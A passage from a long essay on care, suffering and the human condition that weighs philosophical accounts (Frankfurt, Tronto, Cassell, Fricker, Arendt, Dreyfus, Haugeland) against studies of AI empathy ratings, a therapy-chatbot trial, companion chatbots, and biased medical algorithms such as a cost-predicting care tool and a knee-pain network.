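4. The person responds, which shows whether the work met the need (he eats his toast, or he still doesn't).

Whether a machine could recognise Frankfurt's attitude in someone depends partly on its data. With only a log of visits, a behaviour predictor can't distinguish Ruth's love from Martin's fear of gossip, but a language model that had read her messages might. Recognising the attitude doesn't mean having it, and the philosopher John Haugeland thought that machines don't care about anything. Claude shows consistent preferences between activities, but on Frankfurt's account these might be no more than wants, since nothing shows that Claude loses anything when they go unmet.

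A machine's capacity for attention is more mixed. A language model given the story of the toast could explain what Anita noticed and Keith missed. It can also pay a sort of attention by remembering what somebody told it and asking a sensible question. But it depends on what people tell it, and Ruth's father had told nobody about his dentures. Noddings would have a further doubt, because a system with no plans of its own has none to set aside for him.

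Machines can already do some of the work of care. A pill dispenser that unlocks at eight o'clock does part of Tronto's third phase, care-giving, without paying attention to the patient or having any attitude toward them. The fourth phase, care-receiving, is harder to automate because somebody has to find out whether the help worked.

### What a log of visits leaves out

Suppose the agency's workers record each visit on their phones. The last two rows of this table are not in the log.

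| | Keith, Tuesday | Anita, Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the flat | 29 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Tasks ticked | Wash, dress, breakfast, tablets | Dress, breakfast, tablets |
| What he ate | Two bites of toast | A bowl of porridge |
| What the worker learned | Nothing new | His dentures hurt |

Anyone who used the log to rank the two workers would put Keith first, because Anita overran by eight minutes and missed a task. The tick beside "breakfast" records that Keith served it. The log covers only the third of Tronto's four phases, so it contains neither the need that Anita noticed nor the old man's response.

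Good care can also mean doing less. If Ruth's father can fasten his own buttons on a good day, a considerate worker will stand back and let him. The log would then show that dressing took twelve minutes instead of four, but it could show the same if the worker had been on the phone.

The agency could also record his weight every week. A steady fall would show that something was wrong, but not what it was or on whose morning visits it was happening. Asking him would help more, but he might say everything was fine, either because he likes Keith or because he is afraid of losing the visits. Ruth will probably learn more by asking what he had for breakfast.

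The log is useful because it would show that nobody came on Friday, or that a half-hour visit lasted nine minutes, and kindness can't make up for a missed visit. But when the agency treats ticks as a measure of care and pays for them, Anita has a reason to wash him and leave the toast alone.

### Replies from crisis workers and from ChatGPT

Most experiments on caring machines test only a short written reply to someone who has described an experience. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four such studies with 556 participants. In the third, 247 people read ten descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by two replies, one from ChatGPT and one from a trained volunteer at a Toronto crisis line.

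On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated ChatGPT's replies 4.08 for compassion on average and the crisis workers' replies 3.47. They judged ChatGPT's reply better 74% of the time when they did not know who had written each one, and 62% of the time when the researchers labelled them. ChatGPT's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

These results are weaker evidence about crisis work than the comparison suggests. Only five crisis workers took part, and they normally help people by telephone, but here they were writing to nobody in particular. Raters in a further comparison found their replies no more compassionate than those of untrained people whom the researchers had picked for writing well. Perhaps the training makes no difference to compassion, but more plausibly it teaches things that a single written reply doesn't show, such as when to keep quiet. The raters were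 also judging comfort meant for somebody else.

### Feeling heard, with and without a label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked the people who needed comfort about the replies they received. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote back. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written the reply and told others the opposite, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

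A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalysed the study's public data, which cover about 455 people who rated their replies from 1 to 7. The first two columns below give the course's results. The third adds them to estimate how AI replies compare with human replies when both are honestly labelled. Adding them is reasonable because the label had much the same effect on both kinds of reply.

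| | AI wrote it, compared with a person | Label said AI, compared with a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| Connection to the writer | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The AI wrote better replies, but knowing that an AI had written them cancelled most of the benefit. This knowledge reduced people's sense of connection the most. It had the least effect on how accurate the replies seemed, and people were still fairly willing to believe that a machine had understood their situation.

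*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested only the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

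In the first of these studies, the difference in perceived empathy was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, Zhao (2025) repeated the study as a class project with a different language model and 272 people, and found a difference of 0.47. The label clearly affected whether participants thought the writer shared their feelings and wanted to help. Its effect on whether they thought the writer understood them was smaller and could have been chance. Yin and colleagues' data show the same pattern.

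The label also affects human writers. Rubin and colleagues' participants found a reply less empathic when they suspected that AI had helped a person write it. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* warns that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that AI wrote all of them. If so, a friend who writes to the woman with the marmalade could get less credit for a letter she worked hard on.

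### Choosing a person and preferring the machine

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who received what. When Rubin and colleagues offered a choice, people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) also let people choose, then had them rate the replies they received. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they could take a reply from a pile marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. In the fourth study, 148 people described six experiences of their own.

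Participants chose a human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said they felt more heard by them. The gap was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies, about 0.2 when crisis workers and other good writers did, and about 0.26 for people's own experiences.

Participants saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one, so the ratings may make AI look better than it is. Someone might choose AI after a bad day at work but a person after a death, and comfort for a bad day is easier to write. The experiment also compared AI with strangers, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a friend who knew the father.

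Other recent work supports this. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than people did, but only when participants thought it was human. According to Nautilus, 40% of participants in one of Rubin and colleagues' experiments were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply. Probably few of them would actually wait that long, but they evidently wanted something the instant AI reply lacked.

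### Whether empathy has to cost something

The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the experiments with Rubin, argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that empathy takes effort, and that the effort shows recipients that they matter to the person making it. Perry thinks the instant reply lacks this effort. A friend who answers the woman with the marmalade at two in the morning gives up sleep to do it, while a chatbot gives up nothing and would do the same for anyone.

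Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather made a related case about medicine in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022). They argued that good clinical care needs emotional engagement as well as an accurate idea of the patient's state, and that no improvement in engineering will give a machine that engagement. A doctor who is moved by a patient's fear may notice what the patient is avoiding and ask about it. The patient also benefits from knowing that his illness has affected somebody.

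Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and colleagues replied to such views in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). People find empathy tiring and often avoid it, and a nurse at the end of a double shift may have little left. They also give more of it to people they love or resemble than to strangers. AI doesn't tire, and it is available when nobody else is. The psychologist Desmond Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "I can text an AI at 2 a.m." On this view, what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted.

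The experiments partly support both sides. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, as Perry would expect, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human writers. But participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the people had. They may have been answering as if a person had written the AI's words, but if they meant it literally, they were comforted by an effort that nobody had made.

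*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude to its source. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. This is a fair objection to using label effects as evidence that AI empathy is worth less. But because users can be wrong about a chatbot, just as children can be wrong about a parent, the objection applies equally to using high ratings as evidence that AI empathy is worth as much.

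Much of this dispute is about different senses of care. Inzlicht and colleagues have good evidence that AI can produce attentive words, which may be worth a lot to someone who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. But care in Frankfurt's sense is an attitude the giver has, and words can't supply it. If the woman wants somebody to mind that her father is dead, a perfect reply from something that doesn't mind won't give her that. Label effects suggest that many people want someone who minds, although these effects may partly reflect a general dislike of AI, which also puts people off its advice on other subjects.

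A shortage of carers is a good reason to offer AI to people who would otherwise have no one to talk to, but a weaker reason to replace the carers people already have. Giving Ruth's father a talking tablet in addition to Anita's care might do him some good, but an agency under pressure to save money would be tempted to offer it instead of her.

### Comforting someone who is mistaken

A reply can make someone feel heard when a different reply would help her more. In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) object to "emotional pacifiers", chatbots that calm painful emotions and encourage pleasant ones without judging whether either is justified. They point out that emotions carry information and lead people to act. If a manager passes over the best candidate because she is a woman, a colleague's anger may lead him to complain. A chatbot that soothes him removes his motive to act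 and leaves the injustice in place.

Curry and Cercas Curry list four ways in which an emotion can go wrong:

- It may not fit the facts, as when an uncle is proud of his nephew's maths result and the boy cheated.
- It may fit the facts but rest on bad reasons. Tsunamis are dangerous, but not because they cause genetic mutations.
- It may be unwise, like showing justified anger to a man with a gun.
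- It may be morally objectionable, like delight in somebody else's pain.

A pleasant emotion can fail on any of these four counts and a painful one on none, so soothing painful emotions and encouraging pleasant ones has nothing to do with whether they are justified. A friend also takes character into account. She might encourage anger in someone who never stands up for himself, and play down the well-earned pride of someone who is already insufferable. If the friend misjudges this, she is responsible, but it is unclear who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake.

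The usual measures of empathy do little to answer this objection. In their last study, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked participants how far each reply validated the writer, and counted agreement with the writer as part of validation. A reply that gently told the uncle about the cheating would probably have scored lower.

Curry and Cercas Curry go too far when they say that AI cannot understand an emotion and so cannot judge whether it is reasonable. Claude normally questioned the user's belief that her paintings predicted the future, so a current model can sometimes make that judgement.

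A model usually gets only one side of the story. Suppose Ruth writes that Keith is starving her father and she's furious. Her anger might be fair, or Keith might have offered porridge every morning and her father refused it. A friend who lived nearby could go round and look. A language model has to rely on Ruth, who doesn't know, or on the agency's log, which would show that her father had been given breakfast.

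### A trial of a therapy chatbot

Curry and Cercas Curry accept that psychotherapy might be an exception, because validating a patient's feelings can be part of the treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

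Among participants with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with human therapists.

The difference of 3.5 points is large enough for a patient to notice. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were missing out on treatment. The trial can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist, or with a friendly phone call twice a week. The people who built Therabot also ran the trial. Their staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the results don't transfer to a general chatbot that nobody supervises.

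Therabot's users improved on average, whether or not anything cared about them. This is a success in Tronto's sense, since somebody checked whether the help had worked. It does not count against Perry's claim, because a treatment can work without giving the patient everything she might want from another person.

### Months with a companion

Four weeks is short compared with how long some people use AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Companions seem to help in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. But in another study, daily texting with an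 AI reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may explain some of the difference.

The longer-term evidence is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a popular companion chatbot service, at two points in time. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because it reduced users' contact with other people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar pattern, in which lonely people turned to an AI companion for relief and continued use could draw them further from the people around them. Some also felt rejected or bereaved when a company changed or withdrew the companion.

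A survey at two points in time can't fully separate cause from effect. Someone whose marriage is failing may talk to a companion chatbot more and see her friends less, and would have become unhappier without the chatbot too. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one for several months or do without. A user who feels less lonely each evening may not notice that her sister has stopped calling, so researchers would also need to record how often participants saw or phoned other people.

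## Suffering

Anita found out that Ruth's father's dentures hurt by asking why he wasn't eating. If she had asked what he minded most about his mornings, he might have said instead that he had washed himself for eighty years and now a stranger did it. A dentist can stop the pain, but that won't help with his having to be washed by a stranger.

### Cassell's account

Cassell (1982), a physician, distinguished suffering from pain in *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine*. He defined suffering as severe distress associated with events that threaten "the intactness of the person". In his account, a person has a past, a family, work, secrets and an expected future as well as a mind and a body, and damage to any of these can cause suffering.

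Pain can occur without suffering. Cassell described patients who writhed with kidney stones but said they weren't suffering, because they knew what the pain was. Others suffered a great deal from minor discomfort that nobody could explain. People born unable to feel pain can still grieve, so suffering can also occur without pain.

The meaning of a pain can change how much someone suffers from it. One of Cassell's patients controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she believed it was sciatica. When she learned that it came from a spreading cancer, she needed much more. A pharmacy record would show the same rise in dose if the pain itself had got worse.

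Cassell's main example was a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. Her doctors were competent and kind. Her treatment disfigured her, the disease weakened the hand she sculpted with, and she came to dread each recovery because it tempted her to hope again. Cassell wrote that nobody could have anticipated what the sculptor would describe as a source of suffering, and that she "had to be asked". She said some features of her condition were painful or distressing but did not make her suffer.

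Most readers would guess that the sculptor suffered when she lost the use of her hand, and so would a language model. The guess relies on what usually matters to sculptors. Cassell accepted that some losses, such as the loss of a life's work, almost always cause suffering, but he thought each also had features specific to the person. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* quotes his complaint that medical training teaches doctors to remember how cases of a disease are alike, not how they differ. Behaviour predictors have a similar limitation, because they learn from what many patients have in common.

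Asking people whether they are suffering doesn't always reveal it. Cassell noted that people with chronic pain learn to keep it to themselves because others lose interest, and he suspected that there was more suffering than anyone knew about.

### Infants, animals and observers

According to *Suffering and dying well*, Cassell's definition of suffering requires more than grief and sorrow. The person must also understand the event as endangering the core of her personhood. A newborn with a burned hand and a dog in a trap can't do this, so neither suffers by this definition, although most people would say that both do.

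Cassell thought that medicine should aim to relieve suffering, so a definition that leaves out newborns is an awkward guide to their care. This is a problem even if he was describing only one kind of suffering and an infant's pain matters just as much under another name. *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering* points out that, under his definition, an adult's pain counts as suffering only once it is intense and lasting enough to break apart the patient's life. That may exclude a week of toothache, which the patient might well call suffering.

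*What's suffering got to do with it?* contrasts Cassell's subjective account with an objective one associated with the philosopher Stan van Hooft. If suffering depends partly on how badly things are going for a living creature, an observer can recognise it in a baby. But an observer could also insist that a contented adult is suffering. Cassell warned against this with the example of people who endure great pain for a religious goal. An onlooker may see only deprivation even though the person feels triumphant.

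In practice, doctors can use both accounts by asking patients who can answer and watching those who can't. Cases are harder when a patient could answer but somebody uses a number instead of asking.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so they use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used tool of this type. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people a year.

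Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

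The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health system used this as a measure of need. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but at the same level of illness, the system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients.

Suppose that

cost = need × spending per unit of need

and that the system spends $1,000 per unit on white patients and $700 on Black patients. Two patients who each have a need of 10 will cost $10,000 and $7,000. If help goes to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, a white patient qualifies once his need passes 8, while a Black patient has to reach about 11.4. The predictions of cost can be perfectly accurate for both.

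Mullainathan (2021), a co-author of the study, made the same point on a lecture slide, writing that accurate predictions of how much care people use are biased predictions of their health. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus wrote that treatment people can't get is, by definition, cheaper, in a comment that Stoyanovich and Wood reprinted in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

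Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The bias was also fairly easy to reduce, falling by 84% when they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost. No measure taken from medical records is perfect, though. Counting chronic conditions is better than adding up bills, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor will also have fewer diagnoses.

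### A model trained on patients' reports of pain

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also worked on a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis, led by Emma Pierson, which used a different kind of label. Black patients report much more pain from this disease than white patients do, even when their X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. According to Stanford HAI, this had led some people to wonder whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

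Radiologists usually rate these knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Pierson and colleagues suspected that the scale overlooked some causes of pain. Using 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people, they trained a neural network to predict the pain score that the patient had given for each knee in a questionnaire, rather than the radiologist's grade. They then tested it on 1,295 other people.

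In the test group, Black patients' pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points.

| | Radiologists' grade | Network trained on pain reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the racial gap in pain accounted for | 9% | 43% |
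| Share of the gap by income | 16% | 32% |
| Share of the gap by education | 8% | 30% |
| Share of all variation in reported pain | 10% | 16% |

The network's only input was the X-rays, so much of the unexplained pain must be connected with something visible in the knee. The network still predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone, so it wasn't simply detecting a patient's race from the image. But Pierson and colleagues couldn't identify which features of the knee it was using.

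The choice of training patients mattered, as did the choice of label. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, while networks trained on equally large but more varied groups accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The cost algorithm and the knee network both learned to predict their labels reasonably well. The cost algorithm was trained on what a health system had spent on people, so it reproduced the system's neglect of some of them. The knee network was trained on what patients said about their own knees, so it could detect damage that the standard grade missed. If Pierson's team had trained it on the radiologists' grades instead, it would have missed that damage even if it had predicted every grade correctly.

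Even this label differs greatly from suffering in Cassell's sense. The questionnaire measured how much the knee hurt during activities such as straightening it. A roofer who will lose his trade because of his knee and a retired clerk who mostly reads could give identical answers.

### Later work on labels and pain

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad label before anyone uses it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool called AEquity and tests it on the cost problem. The researchers compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels, using a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the available data). They report that this sample was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias.

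A tool like this can only choose among the labels people give it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional checks would have approved cost as a label for need, because cost is easy to measure and predicts future use of care well. Somebody first has to ask whether cost reflects need equally well in groups with unequal access to care.

Automated pain assessment has moved into everyday use, mainly for people who can't describe their pain. By 2025, care homes in several countries were using PainChek, a phone app for residents with dementia. The app scans a resident's face for small muscle movements that often accompany pain. A carer then answers questions about the resident's voice, movement and behaviour, and the app combines the results into a pain score.

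For someone who can no longer speak, the app is probably better than relying on whichever carer is on duty. But its developers, like those of most emotion recognisers, tested it against observers' judgements. They used the Abbey Pain Scale, which a carer or nurse fills in by watching the patient. If a resident's pain doesn't show, both the app and the scale will miss it. A pain score also can't reveal that a resident is miserable because she thinks her husband has stopped visiting, when in fact he has died.

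### Restrained and broken accounts of distress

People who can describe their distress often play it down. In *Stigma and Support in Online Sexual Violence Narratives on Reddit* (2026), common themes in posts that showed internalised stigma included self-blame, minimising what had happened, fear of telling anyone and keeping silent. A system that measured distress by the strength of the language might rate the distress in such posts as mild.

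Kim told Dolan (2026), for PsyPost's *A new study mapped 350,000 relationship stories*, that language models may be less sensitive to people who express distress through understatement, silence or fragments. This could well be true, since Lv and colleagues found that models were worse at identifying hidden emotions than open ones. Kim's much-reported study, *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives* (2026), analysed posts from an online relationship forum. It appears to show the same weakness but doesn't test for it, and its measure of emotion has a serious problem.

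Kim gave each post two scores from 0 to 10. The complexity score combined variation in sentence length with counts of words such as "but" and "because" and phrases such as "I realized". The other score was supposed to measure the intensity of the emotion expressed. Kim then used cut-offs at the top or bottom quarter of the scores to define three unusual groups, and called the remaining posts "coupled".

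| Group | Posts | Average complexity | Average "intensity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 321,248 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Understatement | 20,223 | 1.7 | 9.96 |
| Collapse | 8,040 | 0.9 | 9.95 |
| Overstatement | 2,223 | 9.4 | 0.2 |

Kim interpreted "understatement" as strong emotion in few words, and "collapse" as strong emotion with almost no narrative to hold it together. But the companion paper on the data, *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)*, gives the formula for the second score:

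score = 5 × (*c* + 1)

Here *c* comes from VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative ones. It runs from −1 for the most negative text to 1 for the most positive, so the score is 0 for very negative posts, 5 for neutral ones and 10 for very positive ones. The score measures how positive the wording is, not how intense. The posts in the "understatement" and "collapse" groups average above 9.9, which puts them among the most positively worded in the collection. Neither paper mentions this, but it follows from the formula.

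Suppose a woman writes, "I love my husband. He's kind, funny and generous. He hasn't spoken to me since March." VADER adds up the scores of the words it recognises and converts the total, *s*, into *c* = *s*/√(*s*² + 15). If her positive words add up to 10, *c* is 0.93 and her score is 9.7. The sentence about March would add nothing to that score, and Kim's method would count her post as highly emotional because of the praise.

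A man who writes "He left. I feel worthless and I hate myself" would fare no better. If his negative words add up to −5, his score is about 1. His complexity score is also close to zero, so the two differ little, and his post goes into the "coupled" group, which Dolan's article describes as relatively balanced. *Alexithymia in the Narratization of Romantic Relationships* suggests that such posts matter. It assessed the writers themselves and found that people with great difficulty identifying their feelings wrote sparser accounts of their relationships, with mostly negative emotion words.

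The figure that attracted the most attention was that a language model's range of expression was 1.7 times narrower than people's. Kim had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini write 1,000 texts, scored them on the same two measures and plotted them as dots on a square. He then drew the tightest outline around the dots, like a rubber band around pins, and measured the area inside. The area was 58.68 for the model's texts and averaged 99.51 for samples of 1,000 human posts, a ratio of 1.70.

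The arithmetic is right, but the comparison shows little about distress. The whole square has an area of at most 100, and a few unusual posts near each corner can stretch the outline around nearly all of it. Within the area they covered, the model's texts were spread more evenly than people's. The model's texts were also limited to 600 tokens, roughly 450 English words, while the average human post had 460 words and many were far longer. Since longer posts contain more "buts" and "becauses", the limit alone may have kept the model's texts out of the high-complexity part of the square.

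The model also only wrote texts. Kim never asked it to read a post and judge whether the author was distressed, so the 1.7 doesn't measure whether it would notice distress. He acknowledges that he tested one model with one set-up and did not measure what anyone felt. In a later essay, *Robust to Which Measure?*, he reports that his conclusion about the same posts changed with the measure of emotion. The correlation between complexity and emotional strength was −0.06 when positive and negative sentences could cancel out, and 0.22 when they couldn't.

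In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers had language models rate the distress in posts about well-being and explain their ratings. The models often relied on striking phrases. One treated "lost all hope" as direct evidence of serious hopelessness, although the rest of the post suggested that the writer was venting. Another accepted only named feelings, such as anxiety or sadness, as evidence. In one case, a model mistook a post containing language about self-harm for a routine question about benefits and confidently rated its distress as "none", although the human consensus was "mild".

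These examples show errors in both directions, though they come from explanations the models wrote, which may not match how the models reached their ratings. A model that relies on dramatic words will give ratings that are too high for some people who exaggerate and too low for some who don't. Ratings that are too low are usually more dangerous.

### When a score displaces a patient's word

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to believe someone less than they deserve. Her best-known example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury won't believe Tom Robinson, a Black man telling the truth. Fricker argued that the jury's disbelief wrongs him as someone who knows things, apart from the wrong of the verdict.

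Cassell wrote that when doctors suggest a patient's pain is imaginary or faked, they make her distrust her own perceptions, and the isolation adds to her suffering.

Suppose Denise, a Black woman, tells her doctor that knee pain wakes her every night. If he doubts her because she is Black, that is testimonial injustice by Fricker's definition. But he may have no such prejudice and doubt her only because the radiologist graded her X-ray as mild. The definition doesn't obviously cover this second case, although her knee goes untreated in both.

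Her case may be closer to what Fricker called hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in people's shared concepts prevents someone from making her experience understood. Fricker's example was women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it. Denise has the words for her pain, but the grading scale has no category for what is wrong with her knee.

If Denise says a bone is broken and the X-ray shows that it isn't, her doctor should believe the X-ray. But no X-ray can show that her knee doesn't hurt. A score displaces her word when someone treats it as a better answer than hers to a question like whether her knee hurts, and bases her treatment on it.

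This could happen even with Pierson's network, which was trained on patients' own reports. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, so its typical error would be about 15 points on the 100-point scale, larger than the racial gap. The network is accurate enough to show that a grading scale misses something in Black patients as a group, but not to show that Denise is exaggerating.

Pierson and colleagues simulated using the network to decide who might be eligible for a knee replacement. A knee qualified only if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray score was also bad. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. But another 40% of their knees were severely painful and still didn't qualify. There may be good reasons not to operate on many of those knees, since surgery replaces a damaged joint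 and might not help if the pain comes from elsewhere. A doctor could refuse to operate for that reason and still believe that the patient is in pain.

The strongest argument for using scores is that some patients exaggerate their pain, for instance to obtain opioids, and that doctors' judgements of pain can be prejudiced. A score could correct a doctor who underestimates Black patients' pain. But if the doctor believes Denise only once the computer's score matches what she says, the doctor still gives her word very little weight, and the next patient whose damage doesn't show on an X-ray will be no better off.

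A score can also lead someone to ask a patient more questions. If Ruth's father says he is fine but an app detects signs of pain in his face, Anita has a reason to ask him again, perhaps about his teeth this time. He may still say he's fine, and he may be right, because effort or bright light can also cause a grimace. But if the agency's software records him as in pain whatever he answers, or as comfortable because his face was still, there is little point in asking him.

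## The human condition

Ruth's father is old and frail, needs help getting dressed, and doesn't know how long he has left to live. Philosophers call such circumstances the human condition. The phrase usually covers being born and dying, having a body that can be hurt, depending on others, acting without knowing the outcome, and having to make sense of one's life.

Grief, courage, care and suffering would hardly exist without these circumstances. Nobody would mourn if nobody died, and Nadia wouldn't have needed courage to enter the burning building if fire couldn't hurt her. Some critics therefore argue that a machine can't understand people unless it shares their condition, or at least has something of its own to lose.

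### Arendt and Taylor

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking, keeps the body alive and has to be repeated every day. Work produces things that last, such as tables. Action is what people begin among other people, through what they say and do. It depends on natality, Arendt's term for the fact that every birth brings someone into the world who can start something unexpected. It also depends on plurality, meaning that people are alike enough to understand each other but no two are the same.

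If Ruth tells her brother that he has abandoned their father, he might visit on Sunday or never speak to her again. She can't know which, and she can't unsay it. Arendt thought people could bear this because they can make promises, which make the future a little less uncertain, and because they can forgive.

Arendt also distrusted statistics as a guide to human affairs. Statistical laws hold for large numbers of people, with rare deeds counted as deviations, but she thought those deeds gave ordinary life its meaning. Her main worry about behaviourist theories was that they might become true if society made people's behaviour regular enough.

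The poor predictions of American teenagers' lives fit Arendt's view. Charles's grades recovered after his mother said "no more downstairs", a small action in Arendt's sense. But a decision can also be hard to predict because nobody recorded what led up to it, so bad forecasts don't prove that people have the freedom Arendt described.

In *Self-Interpreting Animals* (1985), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people's feelings depend partly on how they describe them. Ruth's father may think of his mornings as a humiliation. If he comes to see them as something he puts up with so that Ruth can keep her job, his feeling changes, though Anita washes him as before. He can also get the description wrong, like a man who says he cares about fairness when he is only envious. Seeing the mistake would change the feeling again.

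If Taylor is right, an emotion recogniser has no fixed quantity to read off a face. An app that tells an old man he seems humiliated might even change what he feels by offering him a description of it. A language model has more to work with, because it learned from descriptions. But Taylor didn't think skill with words was enough. In *The Concept of a Person* (1985), he wrote that the crucial thing about agents is that things matter to them, and that a machine has purposes only in relation to the people who build and use it.

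### Having something to lose

Martin Heidegger had made mattering central to his philosophy in *Being and Time* (1927). He used "care" for the basic structure of human existence, in which each person's own life is always an issue for them. Death gives care its urgency. Nobody can die in Ruth's place, and she can't use an afternoon she spends on one thing for another. If she and her father could live forever, she could put off seeing him for a century without losing any of their time together.

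Hubert Dreyfus used this philosophy to criticise early AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers at the time stored facts about the world as statements and wrote rules for reasoning with them. Suppose such a program is given the fact that an old man has left his toast uneaten. It may hold thousands of facts about bread, mornings and old men, and it needs a rule to find the few that are relevant. Then it needs another rule to determine when the first one applies, and so on. Anita notices the untouched toast without searching through facts, because she has eaten breakfast all her life and has had toothache.

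According to the encyclopedia entry *Hubert Dreyfus*, Dreyfus concluded that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. He later took an interest in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits smell. A hungry rabbit sniffs about until it finds food, and the experience strengthens connections in its brain according to how well the food met its need. In Freeman's account, the resulting pattern of brain activity reflects what the smell of a carrot means to the rabbit, not just the chemistry of carrots. Freeman ran his model on a computer, so Dreyfus was claiming only that computers were a very long way from doing such things the way people do, not that they never could.

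John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, put the objection most bluntly. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, quotes his remark from 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Haugeland argued that nobody can understand a sentence in isolation, and he described four kinds of background it may need:

- *Rules.* A queen's move in chess makes sense only given the rules and the earlier moves.
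- *Common sense.* If somebody leaves a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, "it" must be the raincoat, since a wet bathtub is no reason to put a coat there.
- *The situation.* Boys who put away their guns and run to the car are ending a game if their father has just arrived, but fleeing a robbery if the police have.
- *A self that can be hurt.* Some stories make sense only to someone who knows what it is to be ashamed, guilty or embarrassed.

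The argument can be set out like this:

1. To understand people, one has to grasp what matters to them.
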